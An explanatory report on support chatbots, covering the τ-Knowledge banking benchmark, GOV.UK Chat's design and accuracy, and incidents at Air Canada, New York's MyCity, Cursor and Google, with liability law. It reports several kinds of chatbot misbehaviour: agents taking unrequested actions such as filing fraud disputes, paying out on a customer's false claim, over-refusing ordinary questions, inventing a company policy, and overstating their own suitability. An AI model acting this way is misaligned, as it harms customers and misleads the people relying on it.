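*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as support agents for an invented bank. The bank's knowledge base has 698 documents covering 21 product categories. Some describe fees and interest rates for customers, and others are internal rules for tasks such as closing an account or replacing a stolen card. Language models wrote the documents from a structured list of facts and people then edited them, so the collection probably has fewer accidental contradictions than a real one.

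The agent also has tools, which are commands that read or change the bank's records. It starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, so the agent can't use one of those unless it finds the right article.

GPT-5.2 plays the customer in each of the 97 tasks, following rules that set what it does at important moments. Under one rule, the customer waits until the agent has frozen all three debit cards, then mentions that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. The average task needs 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls, and the longest needs 33 calls. The agent passes only if the bank's database ends up exactly as it should, so it fails if one record is wrong, even when the conversation was friendly and mostly accurate.

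In one task, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to settle the dispute first. Many agents handled the two requests in the order the customer made them.

The table shows the share of tasks that each of four of the tested configurations completed. In the command-line configuration, the model searches the documents as files with ordinary text-search commands. For the last column, the researchers put exactly the documents each task needs into the prompt.

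| Model | Embedding search | Keyword search (BM25) | Command line | Right documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 24.7% | 24.5% | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.6% | 17.8% | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.6% | 18.6% | 20.6% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 12.4% | 9.5% | 11.6% | 15.7% |

The best agent that had to do its own searching completed about a quarter of the tasks. Shi and colleagues also ran every task four times and counted the tasks an agent completed on all four tries. The best result was 13 of 97 tasks (13.4%), from GPT-5.2 with embedding search.

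If each attempt were independent and had a 24.7% chance of success, GPT-5.2 would complete only about 0.4% of tasks in all four attempts. Instead, it does a small set of tasks reliably, and nearly half of its successes came from tasks it also failed at least once. This makes it more useful than its average success rate suggests, because a bank could find out which requests it handles reliably, give those to the bot and send the rest to staff.

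### What the right documents don't fix

Claude Opus 4.5 failed about 75% of tasks with its best search method and about 60% with the right documents in its prompt. Search and reasoning errors overlap, so this difference doesn't mean that search caused a fifth of the failures and reasoning the rest. An agent can miss a document whose rule it would have misapplied anyway, and that task would still fail if the search were fixed.

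Supplying only the right documents helps partly because it leaves out the wrong ones. Shi and colleagues gave some models a bank's entire knowledge base of 698 documents in the prompt, and the best result was about 12%, half of what GPT-5.2 achieved by searching. Modern models can take in a whole help centre at once, and a shop with five articles should probably put them all in the prompt. For the bank, picking out the relevant documents still mattered a great deal.

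How much the search finds depends heavily on the model that writes the queries. The same embedding search found 57% of the necessary documents when Opus 4.5 used it and 28% when GPT-5.2 used it without reasoning.

Still, 39.7% is the more important number for judging whether better search would make a bot dependable. The model had every rule it needed and nothing else, yet it got most customers' records wrong. The accumulation of errors over many steps explains a good part of this. If a task took 9.5 equally difficult steps and a failure at any of them spoiled the result, a model that got 91% of steps right would complete about 40% of tasks. Real tasks vary in length and difficulty, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a model can score respectably on single replies and still provide poor service.

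Shi and colleagues used language models to explain the failures, then grouped the explanations. The largest group, about 23%, was inefficient searches and unwarranted assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents treated this as a question about credit cards and never checked other accounts. Another 14.5% came from products that affect one another, such as a savings account whose rate rises if the customer also holds a certain card. In about 5%, the agent took steps in the wrong order.

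In about 4%, the agent believed the customer too readily. In one scenario, the agent filed a dispute and saw in the bank's system that it was still under review. The customer then claimed that the bank had approved all the disputes and asked for the money, and many agents paid without checking. An FAQ bot doesn't have this problem because it can't change a customer's balance.

The simulated customers in *τ-Knowledge* are simpler than real ones, with no typing errors or regional language, but the tasks are much harder than most of what a shop's bot has to do. Annotators checked 194 conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made a mistake serious enough to spoil the task. The simulation also barely tests coverage gaps, because 95 of its 97 tasks have their answers somewhere in the documents. The other two test whether an agent avoids inventing an answer when the information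 is absent, which is why agents with no access to the knowledge base still completed about 2% of the tasks.

### Scores since March 2026

Models have improved quickly on this test. In *τ-knowledge*, an update from Sierra, the customer-service company that developed the test, GPT-5.5 leads, completing 37.4% of tasks on the first try and 20.6% on all four tries. Sierra gives the earlier figure for all four tries as 9.3%, but the original paper reports 13.4%. The 9.3% probably belongs to the configuration with the best first-try score, which was not the one that scored 13.4%.

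The top scores on the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, are higher still: 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max, 50.7% for Grok 4.6 and 50.5% for Muse Spark 1.3. The leaderboard may be missing newer models, because Artificial Analysis replaced this benchmark with another test in its main index in September 2026.

These scores aren't strictly comparable with the ones from March. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to corrected tasks and a corrected grading program. The old program had misjudged some agents that recovered from a problem partway through. Most models' scores on the company's index changed by less than a point, but the index averages several tests, so the banking scores could have changed considerably more.

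A model that has to find the documents itself now does better than the best model did in March when it was given the right ones. Better search alone can hardly explain that, so the newer models are probably also better at applying rules. They still fail about half the tasks, which would be unacceptable in a real bank without staff to catch the errors.

According to Sierra, the strongest agents search less but at better moments. GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, down from GPT-5.2's 19.4, and searched again when the conversation changed, for instance when a customer became frustrated and might need a different procedure. Weaker agents searched once at the start and kept to their original plan. These results are compatible with the Minecraft experiments, where extra searching made models less likely to decline, because the answer was missing in those experiments but almost always exists in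 Sierra's tasks.

Some agents also failed by taking actions nobody had requested. When asked to replace a card, they ordered the replacement correctly but then also filed a fraud dispute.

### Putting the rule in the tool

If a model can't be trusted to apply every rule, an owner can build some of the rules into the software around it. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of doing this with five models in the same simulated bank. One agent had three files of written procedures, or "skill files", in its prompt. Another worked under a program that moved it through fixed phases, such as checking identity before changing anything. A third had neither.

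Averaged over all conditions, neither kind of help raised the share of tasks completed, but the effect of the skill files differed with how the agent got its documents. They made no difference or did harm for four of the five models when the right documents were supplied, and made no difference or helped for four of the five when the agent used ordinary embedding search. Of the tasks that only one of the two agents completed, the agent with skill files completed 42.4% when the documents were supplied and 62.7% when it had to search.

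Lim and colleagues conclude that written procedures make up for information the search failed to find. An owner could therefore move the few rules that apply in nearly every conversation from the articles into the bot's permanent instructions. For Pellow, a good candidate would be "ask where the customer bought the kettle before discussing returns".

The phase program did worse than the skill files. It lowered the success rate for four of the five models. It was meant to stop the agent from changing an account before verifying the customer's identity, but it let these changes through when it misidentified the phase of the conversation.

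Lim and colleagues then moved the same check into the tools, so that the command to change an account would not run without a verified identity. Unauthorised changes fell to 0 of 467, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. If Pellow let its bot issue refunds, the refund command could look up the order and block refunds for anything bought in Falmouth. The bot might still promise a customer a refund, but it couldn't issue one.

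### How GOV.UK Chat handles a question

GOV.UK Chat only explains guidance and can't change anybody's records. Most of its design is meant to keep it from explaining the wrong thing.

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, but software removes whole categories of document from the chatbot's collection because they are likely to contain personal data or don't suit a chatbot. In October 2025, the Government Digital Service published an official record saying that about 100,000 pages remained, stored in the search index as roughly 700,000 chunks. At the launch in May 2026, the agency gave the figure as 80,000 pages. Because the filter works on document types, it also removes any useful paragraphs in the excluded documents, which leaves coverage gaps. GOV.UK's publishing system automatically sends each new or updated page to the search index, which should prevent the problem of Pellow's outdated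 warranty article, as long as somebody has updated the page.

A simple pattern check first rejects any question in which it finds a phone number, email address or card number. A language model then chooses whether to return a greeting, explain that it doesn't give advice, ask for clarification or search for an answer. In the October 2025 version, Claude Sonnet 4 made this choice and also wrote the answers.

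The search uses embeddings and then re-ranks the results by type of document. Data scientists and content specialists at the Government Digital Service reviewed every document type on the site to decide how much weight each should get. If GOV.UK covers only part of the question, the model writes a partial answer that points the user to the closest guidance. Every answer links to its sources.

Before the user sees a reply, another call to a language model checks it for advice, tone and quality, and blocks it if it fails. The check adds to the response time, which averaged 10.7 seconds in testing. Users were more satisfied when the researchers simulated faster answers. Showing the beginning of an answer while the model is still writing the rest would let users start reading sooner, but the team would have to redesign the check, which needs the whole answer.

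### What "90% accurate" means

*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) describes two pilots run by the Government Digital Service. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version, and reviewers scored 1,084 questions with their answers. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the government's phone app, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions.

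The agency credits its own data scientists and better language models for the rise in assessed accuracy from 76% to 90%. Some of the change could also come from different users asking different questions, but a 14-point rise is probably too large for that to be the main cause.

The agency's assessors call an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, so a reply that deals correctly with two parts of a question but omits a third is inaccurate. The Government Digital Service reports that answers are often marked inaccurate because of such omissions. An inaccurate answer might therefore be harmless or seriously misleading, depending on what it left out.

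The bot answered 88% of in-scope questions. The rate had been lower in the web pilot, where the bot sometimes gave no answer because of how a user had phrased the question, so the team let it ask for clarification. If the 90% applies to the answers the bot gave, then out of 100 people who ask an in-scope question, about 79 get a fully accurate reply, 9 get an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 get none.

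With the penalty score from the previous section and k = 4, this comes to 0.44 if each of the nine does as much harm as a wrong answer, and to 0.79 if none does any harm. The difference is larger than the gap between most chatbots, and it depends entirely on how serious the omissions are, which the published figures don't show.

Subject experts and automated tools shared the marking. Scores can depend heavily on the judge, as they did in Mohammadi's pilot, but the agency's account doesn't include the share each marked or how often they agreed. The agency also reports that its chatbot scored higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but gives no scores for those assistants.

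In March 2026, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords that the government had assessed the chatbot through user testing and "independent evaluation", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The answer doesn't name the evaluator. According to the agency's own posts, experts from other departments helped to assess answers, and the AI Security Institute, a government body, tried to make the bot misbehave. Pilot users also made 508 attempts to trick it into a harmful or inappropriate reply, and all of them failed. These are good safety results, but the bot could still get facts such as tax thresholds wrong.

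### What users notice

Users' opinions changed far less than accuracy did. Nearly 70% found the 2023 prototype useful, and 73% found the app version useful. The app figure comes from only 45 responses, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 59% to 84%. That range is compatible with a large improvement or with none.

Even a large survey might have missed the change in accuracy, because many people assumed that the bot was right. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that in earlier tests, some people overestimated the bot's accuracy because they trusted GOV.UK. Some believed that information from GOV.UK could not be inaccurate, some that an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly, and some that they would spot any mistake themselves.

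The team now tells new users that the risk of errors is a weakness of generative AI in general, so that they don't think it is specific to this service. A trusted brand makes this risk harder to convey, because users have less reason to doubt an odd chatbot reply from the government than one from an unknown shop.

### Outside tests after the launch

The chatbot became available in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and officially launched on 14 May. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions by then, and that the chatbot performed at the same level as in the pilot. Even if all of those questions were in scope, that performance would mean about 1,300 inaccurate or incomplete answers in seven weeks.

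Tax specialists began to find errors almost immediately. The best-known example concerns tax-free childcare. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, an opinion piece by a consultancy, gives the fullest account. Someone asked what would happen to their eligibility if their income rose by £1,000 from £99,000. The chatbot reportedly answered that they would remain eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level.

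The scheme does have a limit, which is based on expected adjusted net income of £100,000, not salary. On the figures given, the person would be exactly at the limit and not above it, so the conclusion may have been right. But a parent who relied on the answer would not know about the limit, and the next small bonus would take them over it.

The consultancy attributes the exchange to a report in The Times but doesn't name the person who did the test. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) credits The Times's examples, which include wrong guidance on childcare thresholds and capital gains tax, to Dan Neidle, a tax expert and former tax lawyer. He is probably the tester, so the story probably goes back to one person's tests and one newspaper, and the later articles that repeat it add no new evidence. National Technology News' *UK government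 launches Claude-powered AI chatbot* also reports Neidle's general verdict that the chatbot gave "misleading" answers on tax.

LITRG, a British group that works on tax for people on low incomes, ran separate tests in May. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), its report, says the chatbot handled a simple question well. When asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest had to file a tax return, it gave the correct £10,000 threshold and warned that other factors could still require a return.

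When testers asked the chatbot about giving a house to a sister, it replied that no capital gains tax would arise. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may well be due. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) doesn't report which pages the reply linked to, so it's unclear whether the search missed the rule or the model failed to use it.

LITRG's testers also posed as a pensioner on £33,000 and asked whether they had to repay their winter heating payment. The chatbot began by saying no, which is right for someone with no other income. But the £35,000 limit applies to total taxable income, and many pensioners also have savings or a part-time job. The reply then suggested checking total income and linked to the right page, though LITRG points out that a person who reads only the first line would miss this.

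This is the same problem as in Falmouth, except that the user could have supplied the missing fact, so the chatbot should have asked for it. The team had added clarifying questions for ambiguous requests, but the heating question doesn't look ambiguous. It names an amount and asks for a yes or no, and recognizing that the amount is the wrong one requires a good grasp of the rule.

The consumer organisation Which? found an omission of another kind. Asked about tax on rental income, the chatbot correctly gave the £1,000 allowance, the reporting limits and the registration deadline. It didn't mention that landlords must choose between the allowance and deducting their actual expenses, or that new digital reporting rules apply to landlords and self-employed people who earn more than £50,000. When the tester later asked about the new rules directly, the chatbot explained them fully, with thresholds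 and dates. The rules were therefore in the collection and the search could find them, but the first answer left them out because the user hadn't known to ask.

It isn't clear that more articles or a stricter sufficiency check would have helped there, because the passages were enough to answer the question as asked. A content team could deal with some cases by putting related rules on the same page, so that a chunk about rental income also mentions the new reporting rules.

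The chatbot also refused a Which? tester who asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate, saying that it couldn't give advice or couldn't answer. On a third attempt, it said the response didn't meet the service's content guidelines, probably because the final check had blocked the answer. Rewording the question didn't help. The refusals follow the service's rule against giving advice, but the Government Digital Service also wants the bot to offer people a constructive way forward when it can't fulfil a request. A link to the guidance on inheritance tax would have done that.

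### How much the outside tests change the picture

None of the outside testers measured an accuracy rate that can replace the official 90%. LITRG and Which? put common questions to the chatbot, but each described only a few of the answers. LITRG found lower accuracy than that but gave no number, and it warned that its sample was much smaller and limited to tax. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* describes the same tests for professionals, so it isn't a separate result.

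The two findings can easily both be true. For example, if 30% of questions were about tax, and the chatbot answered 75% of those and about 96% of the others correctly, its overall accuracy would be 90%. These figures are invented, but the agency does list tax among the subjects with the strongest demand. Measuring accuracy by topic would settle the question better than collecting more anecdotes, and would also show which subjects the bot should hand over to staff.

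Ministers have claimed more than the evidence supports. The Public Sector Network piece quotes Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, telling The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". The agency has published a comparison with other AI assistants, but not with helpline staff. Staff may also get thresholds wrong, perhaps often, but they can ask about other income, open the caller's record or find a colleague. A score for single answers doesn't measure those abilities.

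The comparison with phone advisers matters because the government hopes to move many calls to the chatbot. According to its press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and research suggests that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. If it answered 50,000 questions a day with 90% accuracy, about 5,000 people a day would get a wrong or incomplete reply. If they had phoned instead, some would have waited a long time for a worse reply, and others would have reached an adviser who asked the right question.

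Some pilot users asked to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information, but the chatbot had nobody to pass them to. The agency is working on hand-offs to departments' own support staff and experimenting with agents that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. An agent that overlooks an income limit while filling in a claim would make the mistake in the user's name, whereas a user whose chatbot reply omits the limit still has a chance to read the linked page.

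## Documented wrong answers and who was held responsible

A user who acts on a chatbot's wrong answer may lose money, which raises the question of whether the chatbot's owner should pay. The best-known decision on that question came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, in a dispute over a few hundred dollars.

### A bereavement fare

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people who travel because a close relative has died. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the reply from Moffatt's screenshot. The chatbot said that customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could get the reduced rate by completing a refund form within 90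 days of the ticket's issue.

The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site. According to that page, the policy did not cover requests made after the trip.

Moffatt bought a one-way ticket that day, bought another on 16 November for the return flight on the 18th, and applied for the refund on 17 November. The application came before the return flight, but the decision doesn't consider whether that ticket qualified under the linked page. Moffatt had also phoned the airline on the first day, and an employee estimated the reduced fare at about $380 Canadian each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether customers could apply afterwards.

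In February 2023, Moffatt sent the airline the screenshot. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still couldn't agree on a refund.

Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must show that the other side owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result.

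Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot just part of the airline's website and the airline responsible for everything on the site. Later accounts often attribute his interpretation to the airline. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), for example, reports that Air Canada said the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

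The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on the site. Rivers found that the airline hadn't explained why customers should trust the linked page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the website against another. Finally, the airline relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but Rivers rejected that defence because the airline hadn't supplied the text. The decision therefore doesn't settle whether such terms could protect a company.

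Damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the trip would have cost at the reduced fare. The decision lists the parts of each price:

| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver |
|---|---|---|
| Paid (fare + charges + tax) | 695 + 62.12 + 37.86 = $794.98 | 681 + 67.12 + 97.26 = $845.38 |
| At the reduced fare | 380 + 62.12 + 22.11 = $464.23 | 380 + 67.12 + 58.13 = $505.25 |
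| Difference | $330.75 | $340.13 |

These add up to $670.88, but Rivers awarded $650.88 because his total for the tickets is $10 too low and his figure for the first reduced fare is $10 too high. With interest and the tribunal's fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02.

### What the case shows about chatbots

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The decision describes a chatbot only as an automated system that responds to a user's input, which fits a scripted bot as well as a language model. According to a Canadian Bar Association article cited by the Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman, the airline hadn't used AI to build the chatbot. This is plausible because Moffatt used it before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

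If the article is right, someone wrote the misleading reply in advance and the bot delivered it unchanged. In that case, the fault was a conflict between two pieces of the airline's own content, like the one between Pellow's gift guide and its Returns article. PYMNTS nonetheless calls the fare policy "fabricated", a word the decision doesn't use.

*Moffatt* is good evidence that a tribunal will hold a company to the text on its website. It isn't evidence of how often language models invent policies, and it offers little guidance on what reasonable care would mean for an owner who uses one. An owner can have stored replies proofread before customers see them, but not replies that a model writes on the spot. Sookman regrets that the tribunal gave so little reason for finding negligence. He thinks Air Canada might have explained how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that the reply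 was wrong without being negligent. He expects later cases to depend on this. An owner who had run a test like Pellow's 380 questions and kept the results would at least have some evidence to offer.

The order of events also matters. Moffatt asked before buying, and Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. The Falmouth customer has already bought the kettle when asking about a refund, so under the tribunal's test it would be hard to show that the reply caused a loss. Someone who ordered an engraved kettle after being told it was returnable would have a much better claim.

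### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, a project to bring city services together online. It ran on Microsoft's AI service. The city had promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages" (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024).

In March 2024, The Markup and THE CITY, two non-profit newsrooms, reported that several answers from New York City's MyCity chatbot would lead businesses to break the law. It said that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three claims are wrong, apart from rare exceptions for landlords.

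The record gives only hints about which part of the system failed:

- **Vouchers.** Quartz points out that the city's own website gives the rule against this kind of discrimination, so the city had written it down. It isn't clear whether that page was in the chatbot's collection.
- **Tips.** According to Quartz, the wrong answer cited the city's information on payroll and tip reporting. That looks like a wrong match, in which a page about reporting tips stood in for the rule on who may keep them.
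- **Minimum wage.** When Entrepreneur asked in April 2024, the chatbot gave $15 an hour. The right figure was $16, and $15 had been right until the end of 2023. An outdated page could explain this, and so could a language model answering from its training.

The reporters could see the replies and their links but not the passages the search had returned. Without those passages, nobody can tell whether a wrong answer came from a wrong match or was made up.

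The city kept the chatbot online, Offenhartz (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *New York City's AI chatbot*, a few days after the first story. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems, and officials corrected some of the answers. They also appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

By 2025 over-refusal had become a large part of the problem. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) cites the agency's own analysis, in which the chatbot failed to answer 23 of 48 questions it should have answered, including how to apply for childcare and who the mayor was. When the auditors asked about business trash disposal, the chatbot replied that it knew only about city government topics. When they repeated the question word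 for word, it gave a detailed answer. The knowledge base therefore probably contained the answer, and the failure came from the search or the decision to decline.

The chatbot's answers also depended on how a question was worded. It gave no useful reply to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but answered in detail once the auditors moved "kid" to the end. The auditors worried that people with learning disabilities or limited English would get worse service.

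The agency replied that the chatbot was consistently over 95% accurate, with almost no hallucinations, and that about 2.25% of responses received negative feedback. The auditors disputed both percentages. The agency had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded rather than the number of questions asked. Dividing by questions asked put accuracy in August 2025 between 84.8% and 92.7%. The feedback rate has the same weakness as containment, because it counts every user who said nothing as satisfied. Over July and August, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the replies, 50 of them negatively. Those 50 negative ratings are about 2.3% of questions but 71% of ratings, and neither percentage is a good estimate of how many users the chatbot failed.

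In January 2026 Zohran Mamdani, successor to the mayor who launched the chatbot, called it "functionally unusable" and listed it as a possible saving of about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February. A member of Mamdani's transition team had proposed the cut after reading the press reports, so the reporting probably did more to end the chatbot than two years of user feedback.

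### A login rule that nobody made

In April 2025, programmers using Cursor, a coding assistant from Anysphere, found that it logged them out whenever they switched computers. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that when some of them asked customer support, someone called "Sam" replied by email that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email said Cursor works with "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

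Sam was a bot, and the company had no such policy. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, said so in an apology on Reddit, according to a report in The Register quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. He explained that the company had changed how it secured login sessions and was investigating whether that change had caused the logouts. By then the story had spread among developers, and some users reported cancelling their subscriptions. The company later began labeling AI replies to support emails.

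This is the clearest documented case of a bot inventing something that wasn't in its articles, because the company itself says the rule didn't exist. But nobody outside Anysphere knows which articles the bot had. It might have had none on logouts, or it might have wrongly inferred the rule from a page about device limits or session security. Either way, a coverage gap almost certainly contributed, because the company was still working out why the logouts happened and so can't have written an article explaining them. The agent in the Amazon support queue made a similar wrong guess about the vanished analysis job, but its draft went to an engineer first, whereas Sam's emails went straight to customers.

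Customers held the company responsible by leaving, and no court was involved. Most of them probably had nothing to claim in a tribunal since, unlike Moffatt, they hadn't bought anything because of the reply.

### Google's summaries in Munich

In June 2026, a German court ruled on text generated by AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. AI Overviews work similarly to chatbots that answer from a knowledge base, but they draw on the open web instead.

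On 9 June, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for unsupported claims in its AI summaries, as Heaton (2026) describes in *You can't blame the AI*. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, though none of the cited sources made that connection. The court treated the claims as Google's own statements. Google had argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The judges answered that a confident, self-contained summary is a statement in its own right, and that the company that published it is still responsible even if a diligent reader could disprove it.

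According to TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026), Google will challenge the judgment and maintains that most summaries are accurate and that the case concerns isolated errors. A higher court may rule differently.

The ruling goes further than *Moffatt* in one respect, because a language model undoubtedly wrote the text. It applies less directly to support bots, since the harm fell on the businesses that the summaries described and not on a customer who relied on them. A shop's chatbot could cause similar harm by inventing a claim about a competitor or supplier, such as that a rival's kettles had failed a safety test.

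### The law in late 2026

Sookman calls *Moffatt*, the Air Canada decision, an incremental step from cases such as a 1972 ruling in which a US appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, write that *Moffatt* doesn't bind South African courts and that no reported case there has tested chatbot liability. They still think the company that deployed the chatbot will probably be liable, because South African law already covers negligent misrepresentation and misleading statements to consumers.

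The two decisions point in a fairly clear direction, but their legal authority is limited. One comes from a small-claims tribunal that heard no technical evidence, and the other faces a challenge. Neither involved a modern support bot with a knowledge base.

A California law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 addresses a different matter, whether customers can get past the chatbot to a person (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026). It covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue across the United States, and customers whose account address is in California. During regular business hours, these businesses must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every channel they use for customer service, including chatbots. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. An earlier draft allowed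 five minutes for the connection.

The law also forbids these businesses from presenting a chatbot as human and requires a clear notice wherever a reasonable person would probably be misled. A bot that signs its emails "Sam" would risk breaking that rule, but the law would not have applied to Anysphere, whose annual revenue of $100 million at the time was too small. It would not apply to MyCity or GOV.UK Chat either, because it covers only private businesses.

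Customers can't enforce this right themselves, because only a public prosecutor can bring a case. The penalty is at most $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. For a company that takes in $500 million a year, $10,000 is 0.002% of annual revenue. Penalties could add up if each customer left waiting counts as a separate violation, but the text doesn't define a violation. A company also meets the good-faith test if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to comply, and that wording is open to dispute. Hospitals' communications about care and billing are exempt, as are credit reporting agencies.

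Still, demand for such a rule is evidently strong. Rick Chavez Zbur, who wrote the bill, called it probably his most popular of the last cycle, in an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). The vendors Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are already building the hand-off into their products, and Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

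The right will mainly help customers who know the chatbot has failed them, such as when it refuses to answer or repeats itself. It does much less about confident errors, because a customer who has just read that Pellow will refund the kettle has no reason to ask for a person. Talking to a person doesn't guarantee the right answer either. Moffatt spoke to an Air Canada employee on the day of the first booking and still came away with the wrong idea of when to apply. The law doesn't change who is liable for wrong answers, since its duties add to those under other laws.

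### Warnings and links as a defence

A warning beside the chat window and a link under each reply may not protect a chatbot's owner from liability. Air Canada lost despite pointing to the link its chatbot had provided, and Google lost despite arguing that users could check its answers.

Sookman notes that Air Canada doesn't seem to have relied on website terms disclaiming liability, though such terms are common. By the end, visitors to the MyCity chatbot had to accept its limitations before using it, and a company that could prove that kind of agreement might do better than Air Canada did. Such an agreement would help less in a case like Munich's, because the publishers were the subject of the summaries and may never have used the service or accepted its terms.

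Relying on users to check a chatbot's answers prevents harm only if they do, and the documented cases give little evidence that they do. Moffatt was one click from the correct page but booked two flights without learning what was on it. In April 2024 the MyCity page told visitors to double-check answers through the links and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, however, it answered yes. GOV.UK Chat's team found that some people trusted the site too much to suspect a mistake.

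The defence depends on how many users open a link before they act, and none of this measures that. The MyCity ratings are weak evidence that few do. Users rated answers to only about 3% of questions, though a rating takes one click. Reading a page of city regulations takes much longer, and anyone willing to do it for every answer would gain little from the chatbot.

Even if every customer read every linked page, links would correct only about 12% of the wrong answers from the Pellow bot that never declines, because only 36 of its 308 wrong answers would link to a page with the right answer. Some of the other customers would notice that the page was about something else, which is useful. But the Falmouth customer would find the 30-day refund stated on the linked page.

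### Why incidents give no error rate

Cases like these don't show whether such errors are rare or common. Calculating an error rate requires the number of wrong answers and the total number of questions, and news stories give neither number.

The wrong answers that become public are unrepresentative, partly because an error that nobody recognises is never reported. Moffatt had a screenshot, a loss of several hundred dollars and the patience to pursue his claim for more than a year. Few people would do that over a £36 kettle. Cursor's customers were programmers who compared notes on public forums, and the errors in New York became public because reporters looked for them.

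One report can also cover an unknown number of replies. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the Cursor case, *Incident 1039*, however many customers received an email from Sam. Of the cases here, only MyCity has a count of questions. If the auditors' August accuracy rates held for both July and August 2025, the chatbot gave between 160 and 335 inaccurate replies in those two months, while the press had reported a handful in two years. If Air Canada's reply was stored, every customer who asked about bereavement fares before the airline corrected it could have read the same sentence as Moffatt.
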